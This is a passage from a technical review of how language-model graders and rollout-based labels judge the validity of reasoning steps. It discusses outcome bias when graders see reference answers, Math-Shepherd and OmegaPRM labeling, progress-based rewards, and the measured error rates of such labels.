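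In many cases the models didn't even do that. With the wrong answer in the text, Qwen3-4B still passed 49.5% of the solutions and Qwen3-235B passed 12.7%. Both the reasoning and the answer were now wrong, so a right answer can't explain those passes.

Sun and colleagues also used probes to follow the models' internal activity during grading. They trained the probes on solutions the model had judged correctly, then applied them to flawed solutions it had wrongly passed. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe's estimate that such a solution was sound started near 50% and climbed above 80% just before the verdict. When they replaced the model's activity at the answer, the estimate fell instead. They interpret the climb as the right answer gradually overriding the model's representation of the flaw. But the model's verdict always matched the truth in the training examples, so the probe may have learned to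 predict the verdict, in which case the climb would only show the model reaching its decision.

The models in this test also gave one verdict for the whole solution, so a grader that changes its verdict because the last line has become wrong is following the instructions. The grader would show outcome bias in a step label if it also changed its mark on an earlier line, but the test didn't ask for separate marks.

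## What changes when a grader is told the correct answer?

When Sun and colleagues changed a solution's final answer, they also made the solution wrong, so a grader could reject it without looking at the steps again. Yeadon and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only what they told AI graders about the correct answer. They also asked each grader to name the first false step, which makes their study a closer test of how a reference answer affects step labels.

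### How the physics study worked

The questions came from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The team kept text-only questions that had one exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. After they removed some that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer, 79 remained. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question in numbered steps, for a total of 237 solutions. The team added no errors, so all the mistakes are the models' own.

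A step counted as false if it contained a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. The grader had to find the first false step, even if the solution later corrected it or it had no effect on the answer. An abandoned approach counted as an error only if it included a false claim.

To locate the first false step, the team collected two independent sets of labels. Physicists labeled 174 of the solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading the exchange and a second set of labels from GPT-5.5. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

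The two sides agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. The study's labels are therefore much less reliable on where an error is than on whether there is one.

In the final set, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with flawed reasoning. Eight models that had not produced the labels then graded the solutions. (The lead author had accidentally consulted one of them, Claude Fable 5, on about three disputed cases, but leaving it out doesn't change the main results.) Each grader worked under several conditions:

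- **Answer-blind:** the grader saw the problem and the whole solution, but no reference answer.
- **Unverified answer:** the grader also saw the reference answer, with a warning that it might be wrong.
- **Certified answer:** the grader saw the reference answer, described as known to be correct, with a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.
- **Revision:** the grader first gave an answer-blind verdict, then saw the certified answer and could change its mind.
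- **One step at a time:** the grader saw no reference answer and judged each step without seeing the later ones.

The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A grader that guesses at random scores 0.5, as does one that flags every solution.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | First false step named correctly |
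|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.614 | 19.6% |
| Answer-blind | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Revision | 0.783 | 41.8% |

(These are averages over the eight graders. The last column covers the 107 flawed solutions, and a grader that misses the error scores nothing.)

### Where the improvement came from

Graders appeared much better at checking reasoning when they were given the certified answer. They flagged 83.6% of flawed solutions, up from 61.9%, and passed 75.7% of sound ones, up from 65.5%. But a program that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the certified one would have had a higher balanced accuracy, 0.888, without reading any of the steps. It would have caught 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and passed all 130 sound ones, but missed every flawed solution with a right answer.

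Yeadon and colleagues split the flawed solutions by whether the final answer was right. Certification raised the share that graders flagged by 29.9 percentage points when the answer was wrong, but lowered it by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%, when the answer was right. The 95% confidence interval for the second change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the study doesn't establish that certification made graders worse at catching errors in solutions with right answers, but it gives no sign that certification made them better. The difference between the two changes is clearer, at 38.2 points, and all eight graders showed it.

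A weak grader can flag solutions with wrong answers almost as often as a strong one when it can compare them with the correct answer. Without the certified answer, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, barely above guessing, while Fable 5 scored 0.844. With it, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%.

Among solutions with right answers, certification led graders to pass more of the sound ones and probably more of the flawed ones too. Balanced accuracy within this group rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597.

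The result for flawed solutions with right answers rests on only 24 cases, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of them. The argument depended on the error in only two cases, the one about the violin and a count of how many values in a series lie below 14. In the count, the model wrongly assumed that two values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still correct. The share of graders who flagged these two solutions fell from 87.5% to 56.2% when graders had the certified answer, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion about errors of this kind.

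The people who made the reference labels also knew the correct answers. If a right answer led them to overlook subtle errors, some of the 130 "sound" solutions are flawed, and a grader that correctly flagged one of them would have been marked wrong.

### Graders placed the error too late

Graders given the certified answer improved more at noticing that a solution was flawed than at finding its first false step. They missed 16.5% of the flawed solutions, down from 38.3%. The share of flawed solutions they flagged too late, after the true first error, rose from 20.9% to 34.7%, a larger increase than in the share flagged at the correct step. The share flagged too early fell slightly, from 14.7% to 11.0%.

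We would expect this from graders that work backward from a wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues say this explanation fits their results, but they did not test it.

Some of the gain in correct placement is also luck, because a grader that flags more solutions will hit the right step by accident more often. After a correction for chance, the score still rose from 0.199 to 0.306 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the reference answer helped graders find errors. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final labels all agreed on the step, correct placement rose from 38.2% to 63.2%. Showing graders the answer would give a developer better first-error labels for solutions with wrong answers, although many of those labels would still mark too late a step.

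### Changing only the supplied answer

The split result compares different solutions, and errors may be harder to see in solutions that reach the right answer. To remove that difference, Yeadon and colleagues ran a paired test with seven of the graders. They kept each solution and the prompt for the certified condition the same, and replaced only the answer they described as known to be correct.

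One half of the test used 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers. Each solution's wrong answer was presented to the grader as correct, so that the grader would believe the solution had succeeded. The flagging rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true reference answer (95% interval 60.2 to 71.1), and 38.9 points lower than with no reference answer at all.

In the other half, they took 50 sound solutions and, for each, certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points (interval 45.1 to 69.9).

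| Grader | Answer-blind balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions: wrong answer certified, compared with no answer | Sound solutions: wrong answer certified, compared with true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.540 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.595 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
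| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.844 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

(The last two columns show changes in the share of solutions flagged, in percentage points.)

Even the best graders were affected. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed solutions when it had no reference answer, but only 19.2% when the answer it was told was correct matched the solution's wrong one. Weak graders lost fewer useful flags, partly because they had raised fewer to begin with. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, flagged 94.5% of all solutions when it had no reference answer, and kept flagging most of them whatever answer it saw.

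The reference answer also affected whether graders marked specific steps as wrong. In 177 cases, a grader had correctly identified the step containing the error without seeing a reference answer. When the same grader was given the true answer, it passed the solution in only two of those cases. When it was told that the solution's wrong answer was correct, it passed 98 of them, or 55.4%. These graders could find the error but often did not mark it when they were told the answer was right.

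This test fills part of the gap left by the study of planted flaws, because it uses ordinary errors from solutions that really did go wrong and keeps the text the same across conditions. It still differs from grading a right answer with flawed reasoning. The grader is told that a false answer is correct, and a strong grader's own calculations may contradict that, which could have made the effect smaller than it would be if the answer were true. On the other hand, graders in the answer-blind condition may have flagged some of these solutions because the answer looked wrong, and being told it was correct would remove that reason even for a grader that had found no faulty step. This second objection applies less to the 177 cases, where the grader had already located the error.

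Of the 199 new flags on sound solutions, 165 (82.9%) blamed a step before the conclusion instead of just reporting that the answers disagreed. This doesn't show that graders prefer to blame earlier steps. A grader that trusts the reference answer has to conclude that some step is false, and the final line may follow from the one before. If the sound solutions were about ten steps long, like the flawed ones, choosing a step at random would also have blamed an earlier step about 90% of the time. The result does show that a wrong reference answer can lead graders to mark valid steps in the middle of a solution as false, where a developer who checks only the last line wouldn't notice.

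### Does it help to commit first, or to see one step at a time?

In the revision condition, graders saw the certified answer alongside the verdict they had given without it. When they had passed a solution with a wrong answer, they changed their verdict 93.8% of the time. When the solution had a right answer but flawed reasoning, they changed it 18.0% of the time. This is unsurprising because a matching answer is no sign that anything is wrong.

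Graders also withdrew flags after seeing the correct answer. Models often change a verdict just because they are asked to reconsider, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a control in which graders reviewed their verdict without seeing the answer. Compared with this control, seeing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41.4 percentage points on sound solutions and by 18.9 points on flawed solutions with right answers. On average, graders kept a larger share of correct flags than of mistaken ones, but they also withdrew some correct flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro separated sound from flawed solutions most clearly among the graders with enough cases to judge. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B withdrew flags about equally often from both.

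When graders committed before seeing the certified answer, they correctly identified 41.8% of first errors, the highest rate of any condition. But they also flagged more sound solutions as wrong than when they saw the answer from the start, so their overall balanced accuracy was slightly lower.

Grading one step at a time might keep the ending from influencing the labels, because the grader can't know what answer the solution will reach, although it can still work out the problem for itself. Graders did slightly worse this way than when they read the whole solution without a reference answer. They missed 42.2% of the flawed solutions, compared with 38.3%, and correctly identified the flawed step less often.

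One possible reason is that graders rely on the ending as a clue even when nobody has certified it. But the condition changed other things too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss comes from hiding the ending. Later steps can help a reader understand an earlier one. Graders also had to judge every step separately, and a single false alarm was enough to flag the whole solution, so longer solutions were more likely to be flagged by mistake. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound solutions in this condition, while Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

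### Does this count as hindsight bias?

The AI graders behaved similarly to people in hindsight experiments, especially the physicians who found more cognitive biases in a workup when the diagnosis was wrong. The graders found faults in sound steps when they believed a solution had failed, and when they believed it had succeeded, they stopped reporting faults they could otherwise find.

Outcome bias describes the 98 withheld labels better than hindsight bias does, except where the grader was unsure of its own physics. The study did not measure hindsight bias in the strict sense, because the graders never estimated how likely the solution had been to fail or how foreseeable its failure was.

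Yeadon and colleagues say that the graders' behavior may be rational. The prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct, and a reliable answer is evidence about the reasoning, as in the Bayesian defense of using outcomes. The study's figures support this for an average grader. Among solutions with right answers, graders without the reference answer flagged about 34.5% of the 130 sound ones and 52% of the 24 flawed ones, so about 78% of these flags were false alarms. A grader with this record should usually withdraw its flag when told that the answer is right.

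A better grader has less reason to defer to a certificate of correctness. Fable 5 flagged only about 4% of the sound solutions in the answer-blind condition, so its flags were much stronger evidence of an error. Yet it was one of the graders most affected by the false certificates. It may have trusted the prompt too much, or taken "known correct" literally, which would be a fair reading of its instructions.

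Even if every verdict was reasonable, the score of a grader that has the reference answer combines two skills, checking the argument and comparing the conclusion, and a high score may come almost entirely from the second. The study doesn't show how large the effect would be for human annotators or for a solution written to deceive a grader. It used only physics questions and seven or eight models that the team chose.

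### Wrong reference answers

Developers sometimes give graders a wrong reference answer by accident. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the references for 14 of the 79 questions they kept, so these mistakes don't affect the main results.

When the reference answer is wrong, graders will tend to pass faulty steps in a solution that makes the same mistake, which could happen if a model had memorized the published answer. They will also tend to find nonexistent errors in correct solutions. The team cites earlier work in which deliberately corrupted reference solutions led AI graders to mark correct physics as wrong.

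A reference answer can also mislead a grader without being wrong. The team discarded a question about metal fatigue whose answer depended on how many loading cycles a part should survive. The reference answer was based on 10 million cycles, but 1 million is equally standard. A solver who chose 1 million could reason perfectly and still appear to have failed.

Suppose 3% of 1,000 sound solutions conflicted with their reference answers, about the rate of faulty problems that Ren and colleagues found. At the rate in the paired test, those 30 conflicts would add about 17 false errors. Graders make many more mistakes than that anyway, but these would be systematic, because every solution to the same question would be graded against the same wrong reference. A PRM trained on the labels could learn to penalize a particular piece of correct physics.

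### Tests of hindsight bias in language models

Researchers have also tested language models for hindsight bias more directly, by asking for probabilities before and after disclosing an outcome. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. For example, someone might drop a glass, which either breaks or doesn't. In the foresight condition, a model estimated each outcome's probability from the description alone. In two other conditions, it learned which outcome had happened and had to reconstruct the prediction it would have made. Only one of these two conditions included an instruction to ignore the outcome.

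Each request was a separate conversation, so the model had no access to any earlier estimate. The test therefore resembles Fischhoff's hypothetical design, except that the same model supplied both the informed and the uninformed estimates. The table shows how far the informed estimates differed from the uninformed ones, in percentage points. A positive number means that the model rated the outcome as more likely when told it had happened.

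| Model | With the instruction to ignore the outcome | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | −3.1 |

(The last column combines two differences that Jhang reports.)

With the instruction, no model showed the usual bias on average, and most shifted slightly the other way. Fischhoff's students, by contrast, still raised their estimates under a similar instruction. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause. Jhang notes that the wording of the question, noise in the original estimates, or earlier exposure to the public items could have contributed.

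Without the instruction, three models shifted by almost 50 points. They may have thought the question was whether the outcome happened, in which case a number near 100% is the right answer, so the shift isn't good evidence of a hindsight bias several times larger than the human one. In another condition, Jhang disclosed the outcome and repeated the original question, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered 100% every time. Sonnet 5.5 and the high-reasoning version of Gemini apparently understood without the instruction that they were being asked for a reconstruction.

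The results also depend on the form of the answer, so a model that shows no hindsight bias in one format may show some in another. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number, and kept the instruction to ignore the outcome, the shift for gpt-oss-120b went from zero to +6.2 points, and the shift for high-reasoning Gemini went from −4.0 to +0.5.

These findings don't transfer easily to step grading. Jhang's models estimated the chances of everyday events, whereas a grader decides whether a claim is true and follows from earlier ones. The instructions also differed. Yeadon and colleagues warned graders that a right answer doesn't prove the reasoning sound, but in the certified condition they also encouraged graders to use the answer. They never asked a grader to ignore a certified answer it had seen, so their study doesn't show whether that instruction, which worked for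 Jhang, would work for step labels. The instruction would matter most for rules like PRM800K's, which call for something like a forecast.

Two other studies are further from grading. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin et al., 2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. The models date from 2024 or earlier, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and such a broad test measures general susceptibility to a bias rather than the ability to check an argument. According to Jhang, *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar et al., 2026) had models compare clinical timelines and found that their judgments shifted when they could see later data. This is closer to the medical reviews in earlier sections than to step grading, since a patient's later course can reveal real facts about their earlier condition.

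In Jhang's study, the outcome was in the prompt, where the model could identify and disregard it. Knowledge from training seems harder to exclude. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues asked models to reason as if it were an earlier date, in tasks such as predicting stocks and writing about events. The models often used later knowledge, even when the cutoff was explicit. The study tested prediction rather than grading, but an AI grader that has memorized the answer to a published problem may have the same difficulty.

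## What does a label taken from rollout success measure?

The graders in the physics study read the steps, even when the supplied answer swayed them, but a program that computes rollout labels only counts how many rollouts reach the reference answer.

### From a partial solution to a label

The idea of judging a step by its continuations is older than language models. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) traces it to methods that compare candidate moves by continuing from each with the same strategy and seeing what happens. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, applied it to written mathematics. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and label step *t* as follows:

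1. Cut the solution after step *t*, keeping the problem and steps 1 to *t*.
2. Have a completer continue from the cut *N* times. The sampling is random, so the rollouts differ.
3. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the reference answer.
4. Turn the *N* results into a soft label or a hard label.

```
soft(t) = (number of rollouts that reach the reference answer) / N
hard(t) = 1 if at least one rollout reaches it, otherwise 0
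```

Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and labeled about 440,000 solutions. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, with one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". Those names describe value accurately, but other researchers use the same rule and call the steps correct or incorrect, as in *SCAN* (2025).

The hard label is based on the assumption that a solver can still reach the right answer from valid steps but not from an invalid one. But solvers sometimes correct an invalid step or make a mistake after a valid one.

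### What eight rollouts can show

Suppose a completer recovers from a certain invalid step 10% of the time. On another, much harder problem, it reaches the right answer only 5% of the time from a valid step. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *N* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For eight rollouts:

| | Invalid step, 10% success | Valid step, 5% success |
|---|---|---|
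| Chance that the hard label is 1 ("correct") | 57% | 34% |
| Chance that the hard label is 0 ("wrong") | 43% | 66% |
| Average soft label | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The hard label is more likely wrong than right for both steps. The soft label is low for both, and on average it equals the true success rate. As a measure of validity, though, it ranks the steps in the wrong order. With eight rollouts each, the invalid step gets the higher soft label 43% of the time, the valid step gets it 17% of the time, and they tie the other 40%.

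More rollouts make the soft labels more precise, but the labels settle at 0.10 for the invalid step and 0.05 for the valid one, so the invalid step still scores higher. With 64 rollouts, the valid step gets a positive hard label 96% of the time and the invalid step gets one 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that their hard labels became less accurate when they used more than four rollouts, and suspected that false positives of this kind were the cause.

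A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If a step needed two successes out of eight, the invalid step would pass only 19% of the time, but the valid one would fail 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend accepting a step after a single success.

Studies disagree on whether hard or soft labels train better PRMs. Wang and colleagues found little difference. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference until they discarded solutions where an AI judge and the rollouts gave different locations for the error, after which hard labels did much better. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction. But Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) got better results from soft labels in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*.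 Their PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

### Searching for the first error

Generating rollouts after every step takes a lot of compute, so OmegaPRM, an algorithm by Luo and colleagues, uses binary search to find only the first error. It starts with a solution that has a wrong answer and generates rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second. If none does, it searches the first half. In one of their examples, 25% of rollouts succeed after step 4, 50% after step 6 and none after step 7, so OmegaPRM labels step 7 as the first error.

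For a solution with *M* steps and *k* rollouts per check, the number of rollouts grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*. Luo and colleagues aimed to divide solutions into about 16 pieces and used eight rollouts per check. The search then needs about four checks, or 32 rollouts, compared with 128 for checking every piece. OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts and starts new searches from them. With the same amount of compute, it produced 75 times as many labels as the step-by-step method.

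The search assumes that no check gives a false result. Suppose step 3 of 16 is invalid, but the completer still reaches the correct answer 10% of the time when it starts after step 8. There is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight rollouts succeeds. If one does, the search accepts the first eight steps, including step 3, and places the first error at a later step.

### Is this outcome bias?

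A label can be computed from outcomes without being an instance of outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's raters erred by letting a single spin of the wheel change their opinion of a gamble whose odds they knew. In decision theory, the quality of a choice depends on its expected result, averaged over everything that could happen. Someone who spun the wheel a thousand times and found that the gamble paid out 80% of the time would be estimating the probability of winning, which a judge of that gamble needs to know.

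The soft label does something similar for a step. The completer writes a new continuation from the cut, so later mistakes in the original solution don't lower the step's label. In the cinema solution that went wrong only in its last subtraction, a competent completer would nearly always succeed from steps 1 and 2, so both would get labels close to 1.

The comparison with decision theory is imperfect, because a good choice is one that compares well with the alternatives, while a rollout label measures only the chance of success after the step. In the example above, the valid step gets 0.05 because the problem is hard. Similarly, a doctor who chooses the best treatment for a dying patient doesn't deserve a low mark just because most such patients die. How much a step changes the chance of success is a fairer measure of the choice than the chance of success after it.

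A more basic objection is that a step's validity isn't an expected result. "Fifteen rows of 12 seats make 170 seats" is false no matter who continues from it. Jia and colleagues point out that once a solution contains an error, every longer portion of it does too. But value can recover if a later step corrects the error.

Even with a better completer, rollout success would not be the same as step validity. *SCAN* attributes wrong labels mainly to the completer's limitations, and a stronger completer would fail less often after valid steps. But a perfect completer would also recover from every mistake, so every step would get a label of 1.

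An example in *Math-Shepherd* shows how far value and validity can differ. In an exam problem, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The trained PRM chose one solution from 256. As printed, the solution's second step gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d*, where *d* is the difference between consecutive terms. The correct sum is 108 + 15*d*, but the PRM scored the step 0.85.

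The mistake is fairly harmless. The two sums are equal only if the seventh term, 18 + 6*d*, is zero. A solver who adds that term to the wrong six-term sum and sets the two sums equal still gets *d* = −3, because the error cancels. The chosen solution found −3 and reached the correct final answer. A score of 0.85 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the step's value, although the step is false.

Whether a rollout label is biased depends on what the developer uses it for. As an estimate of a step's value, it isn't biased by the outcome, because it is meant to estimate the chance of a good outcome. A developer who uses it to judge whether a step is valid makes much the same mistake as Baron and Hershey's raters, but relies on an average of several outcomes instead of a single one.

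### Why a developer might want value

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the strongest case for measuring value. They want a model to reach right answers more often, through reinforcement learning or through search, which extends several partial solutions and drops the least promising. They argue that rewards for this purpose don't need to reflect whether a step is mathematically correct, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer.

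They propose rewarding *progress*, which is the change in the probability of success across a step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the *advantage*.

```
progress of step t = Q(t) − Q(t−1)
```

Here *Q*(*t*) is the probability of success after step *t*, which the soft label estimates. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the difference matters. One step raises the probability from 10% to 50%, and another lowers it from 60% to 55%. Both will almost certainly get a hard label of 1, and a search that keeps the partial solution with the highest value will choose the second step, even though it lowered the probability of success.

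Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second model, the *prover*, and add it to the value under the model they are trying to improve:

```
reward for step t = Q_model(t) + α × [Q_prover(t) − Q_prover(t−1)]
```

The constant α sets the weight of progress. The prover has to be a different model from the one being trained, because standard reinforcement learning on final answers already accounts for the trained model's own progress. It also has to be of middling strength. If the prover is so weak that it always fails, or so strong that it always succeeds, its success rate is the same after a useful step as after a useless one. Models trained on values from strong provers learned only to rephrase the question.

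One way to build a prover is to let a model make *K* attempts and keep the best one. If a perfect checker picks the best attempt, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *Q*)^*K*. Suppose a step raises *Q*, the model's own chance of success, from 10% to 30%. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 34% to 76%, so the progress is easier to see. With 32 attempts, it rises from 97% to almost 100%, so the same step appears to achieve very little. In the team's search experiments with a small model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

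This is also the formula for the average hard label. So a hard label measures value too, but for a completer that gets *N* attempts and succeeds if at least one is right.

In search, the method of Setlur and colleagues beat ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model (ORM) by more than 8% in accuracy. In reinforcement learning, it improved accuracy by more than 6% and needed a fifth to a sixth as many training samples. These are large gains for a developer who wants right answers, but the team checked only final answers, so the results don't show that the reasoning became sounder.

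### Does progress track validity better?

Measuring progress can correct both mistakes in the worked example. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from scratch. They weight each rollout using the probability the completer gave its text, and label the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. If the completer solves the first problem 60% of the time from scratch, the invalid step has a ratio of 0.17 and fails. If it solves the hard problem 5% of the time from scratch, the valid step has a ratio of 1 and passes.

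Two comparisons suggest that progress labels are better than ordinary hard labels for training models to find errors. Xiong and colleagues trained AI judges on rollout labels and tested them on ProcessBench, whose labels describe validity. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored 53.8 out of 100 when trained on hard labels, 61.9 with labels based on Setlur and colleagues' combined reward, and 60.5 with labels based on the ratio of the success rate after a step to the rate before it. For a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, the three scores were within two points of each other.

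Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, ran a similar comparison on PRMBench, another test of step checking. Their PRM scored 38.8 with ordinary rollout labels and 49.6 with Setlur and colleagues' reward. The higher score makes sense if invalid steps usually reduce the chance of success, even when some rollouts recover from them.

Lee and colleagues also measure progress without rollouts. They calculate how much a step increases the probability a model gives to the reference answer, then subtract the average change for several wrong answers. PRMs trained on these labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, and the labeling took 84% less time than labeling with rollouts. But a step that stated the right answer without justification would presumably get a very high label.

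No measure of progress matches validity exactly. A valid substitution can lower the chance of success if it leads to long, error-prone algebra, and a false statement like 108 + 30*d* may barely change it.

### Keeping two labels

Some developers record validity and value separately. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) train one model with two outputs. One predicts correctness and is trained on judgments by the AI model DeepSeek-V3. The other predicts the chance of eventual success, and the team tried training it on both rollout labels and labels copied from the final answer. The idea comes from A\*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining.

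Chen and colleagues used the combined score to choose among 512 solutions to each competition problem in MATH-500. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the chosen solution was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a PRM trained only on correctness and 60.4% for one trained in the style of *Math-Shepherd*. The combined score also detected errors better than either score alone. The correctness score was better on early steps and the value score was better on later ones, perhaps because a completer that starts near the end has fewer chances to repair a mistake or make a new one.

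Adding the two scores hides the difference again, though. If both count equally, an invalid step that is easy to repair might get 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and a valid step on a nearly hopeless path might get 0.95 + 0.05 = 1. A developer who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound has to look at the correctness score by itself.

*Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) separates the two more clearly, for AI agents that act step by step in an environment. It starts from a known error and runs two sets of continuations with the same budget. One set continues from the error, and the other first undoes it. If at least half of the continuations from the error succeed, it still counts as an error, but a recoverable one. It counts as irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter succeed from it and at least half succeed after it is undone. All other cases count as ambiguous.

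A judge can make a similar distinction without rollouts. In *SCOPE-RL*, "useful" steps make real progress toward the solution, while "mechanical" steps are correct but mostly carry out calculations. Both kinds of step are valid, so a low mark for progress doesn't imply that a step is wrong.

### When one quantity stands in for the other

Rollout labels cause no confusion as long as developers say what the labels measure. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) does this by explicitly defining the quality of a step as the step's value.

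Xiong and colleagues are less consistent in how they train their judge. They instruct it to check whether a new piece of reasoning contains "any explicit errors", but reward it during training for matching a label computed from rollouts. If the judge correctly reports a mistake that the completer can easily repair, it may lose the reward. Training could therefore teach the judge to accept errors that don't affect the final answer, as a person with outcome bias would.

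Developers who confuse the probability that a step is valid with the probability of eventual success also make mistakes when they combine step scores. Suppose each of the first five steps of a solution has a score of 0.8. If the scores are independent probabilities that each step is valid, the chance that all five are valid is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they are probabilities of eventual success, multiplying them makes no sense, because all five estimate the chance of the same event at different points. The latest estimate, 80%, already reflects the earlier steps.

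Zhang and colleagues tested this by using PRMs to choose among finished solutions. The score of the last step worked clearly better than the product or the minimum of all the scores for PRMs trained on rollout labels, but the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or an AI judge. Luo and colleagues had multiplied the scores of their rollout-trained PRM, and Wang and colleagues had used the minimum.

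Developers can also make the opposite mistake of using a validity score to guide a search, which requires an estimate of each unfinished solution's chance of success. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) tested search with a Qwen model and its associated PRM, presumably the one Zhang and colleagues trained to detect errors. The PRM's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success and became less reliable deeper into a solution. Searching with them took more computation than choosing among complete solutions and gave no statistically significant improvement. The test used only 23 problems, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but there is no particular reason to expect a PRM trained to find errors to predict success well.

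## How often are rollout labels wrong, and what do models trained on them learn?

As a measure of validity, rollout labels contain many false positives (invalid steps labeled correct) and many false negatives (valid steps labeled wrong), and both kinds of error affect what a PRM learns.

### Measured error rates

Several teams have compared rollout labels with human ones. Wang and colleagues hand-annotated 160 steps from grade-school problems to check their own *Math-Shepherd* labels. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried four completers on 50 problems from PRM800K. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tested seven Qwen models on PRM800K labels.

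*SCAN* applied a stricter test to the solutions in ProcessBench. It counted a solution as correctly labeled only if the rollout labels placed the first error at the right step or correctly showed no error.

| Study | Unit | Completer | Correctly labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | Step | LLaMA2-70B, four rollouts | 86% |
| *Athena* | Step | Two 7B models | 78.2%, 80.1% |
| *Athena* | Step | Two models with 70B or more | 83.4%, 84.7% |
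| Noise-aware learning | Step | Seven Qwen models, 1.5B to 32B | 61.0% to 66.5% |
| *SCAN* | Solution | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.2% |
| *SCAN* | Solution | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% |

The last two figures look worse partly because one wrong label can make a whole solution count as mislabeled. If each label in a ten-step solution independently had a 93% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 48% of the time.

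These totals don't separate false positives from false negatives, but *SCAN* shows where each tends to occur. For each problem, the team measured how often the completer succeeded in 16 attempts from scratch. On problems it seldom solved, the labels tended to place the first error too early, because the completer failed even after valid steps. On problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually solved, they tended to place it too late, because the model corrected mistakes. Llama's late placements were spread more evenly across easy and hard problems. Labels were most reliable on problems the completer usually solved, and the errors they misplaced there were often off by only a step or two.

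*ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in questions that require looking up documents. Most questions got high scores throughout, while the hardest often got zero at every step. A PRM can't learn which step was bad from either kind of question.

### Why a stronger completer can make labels worse

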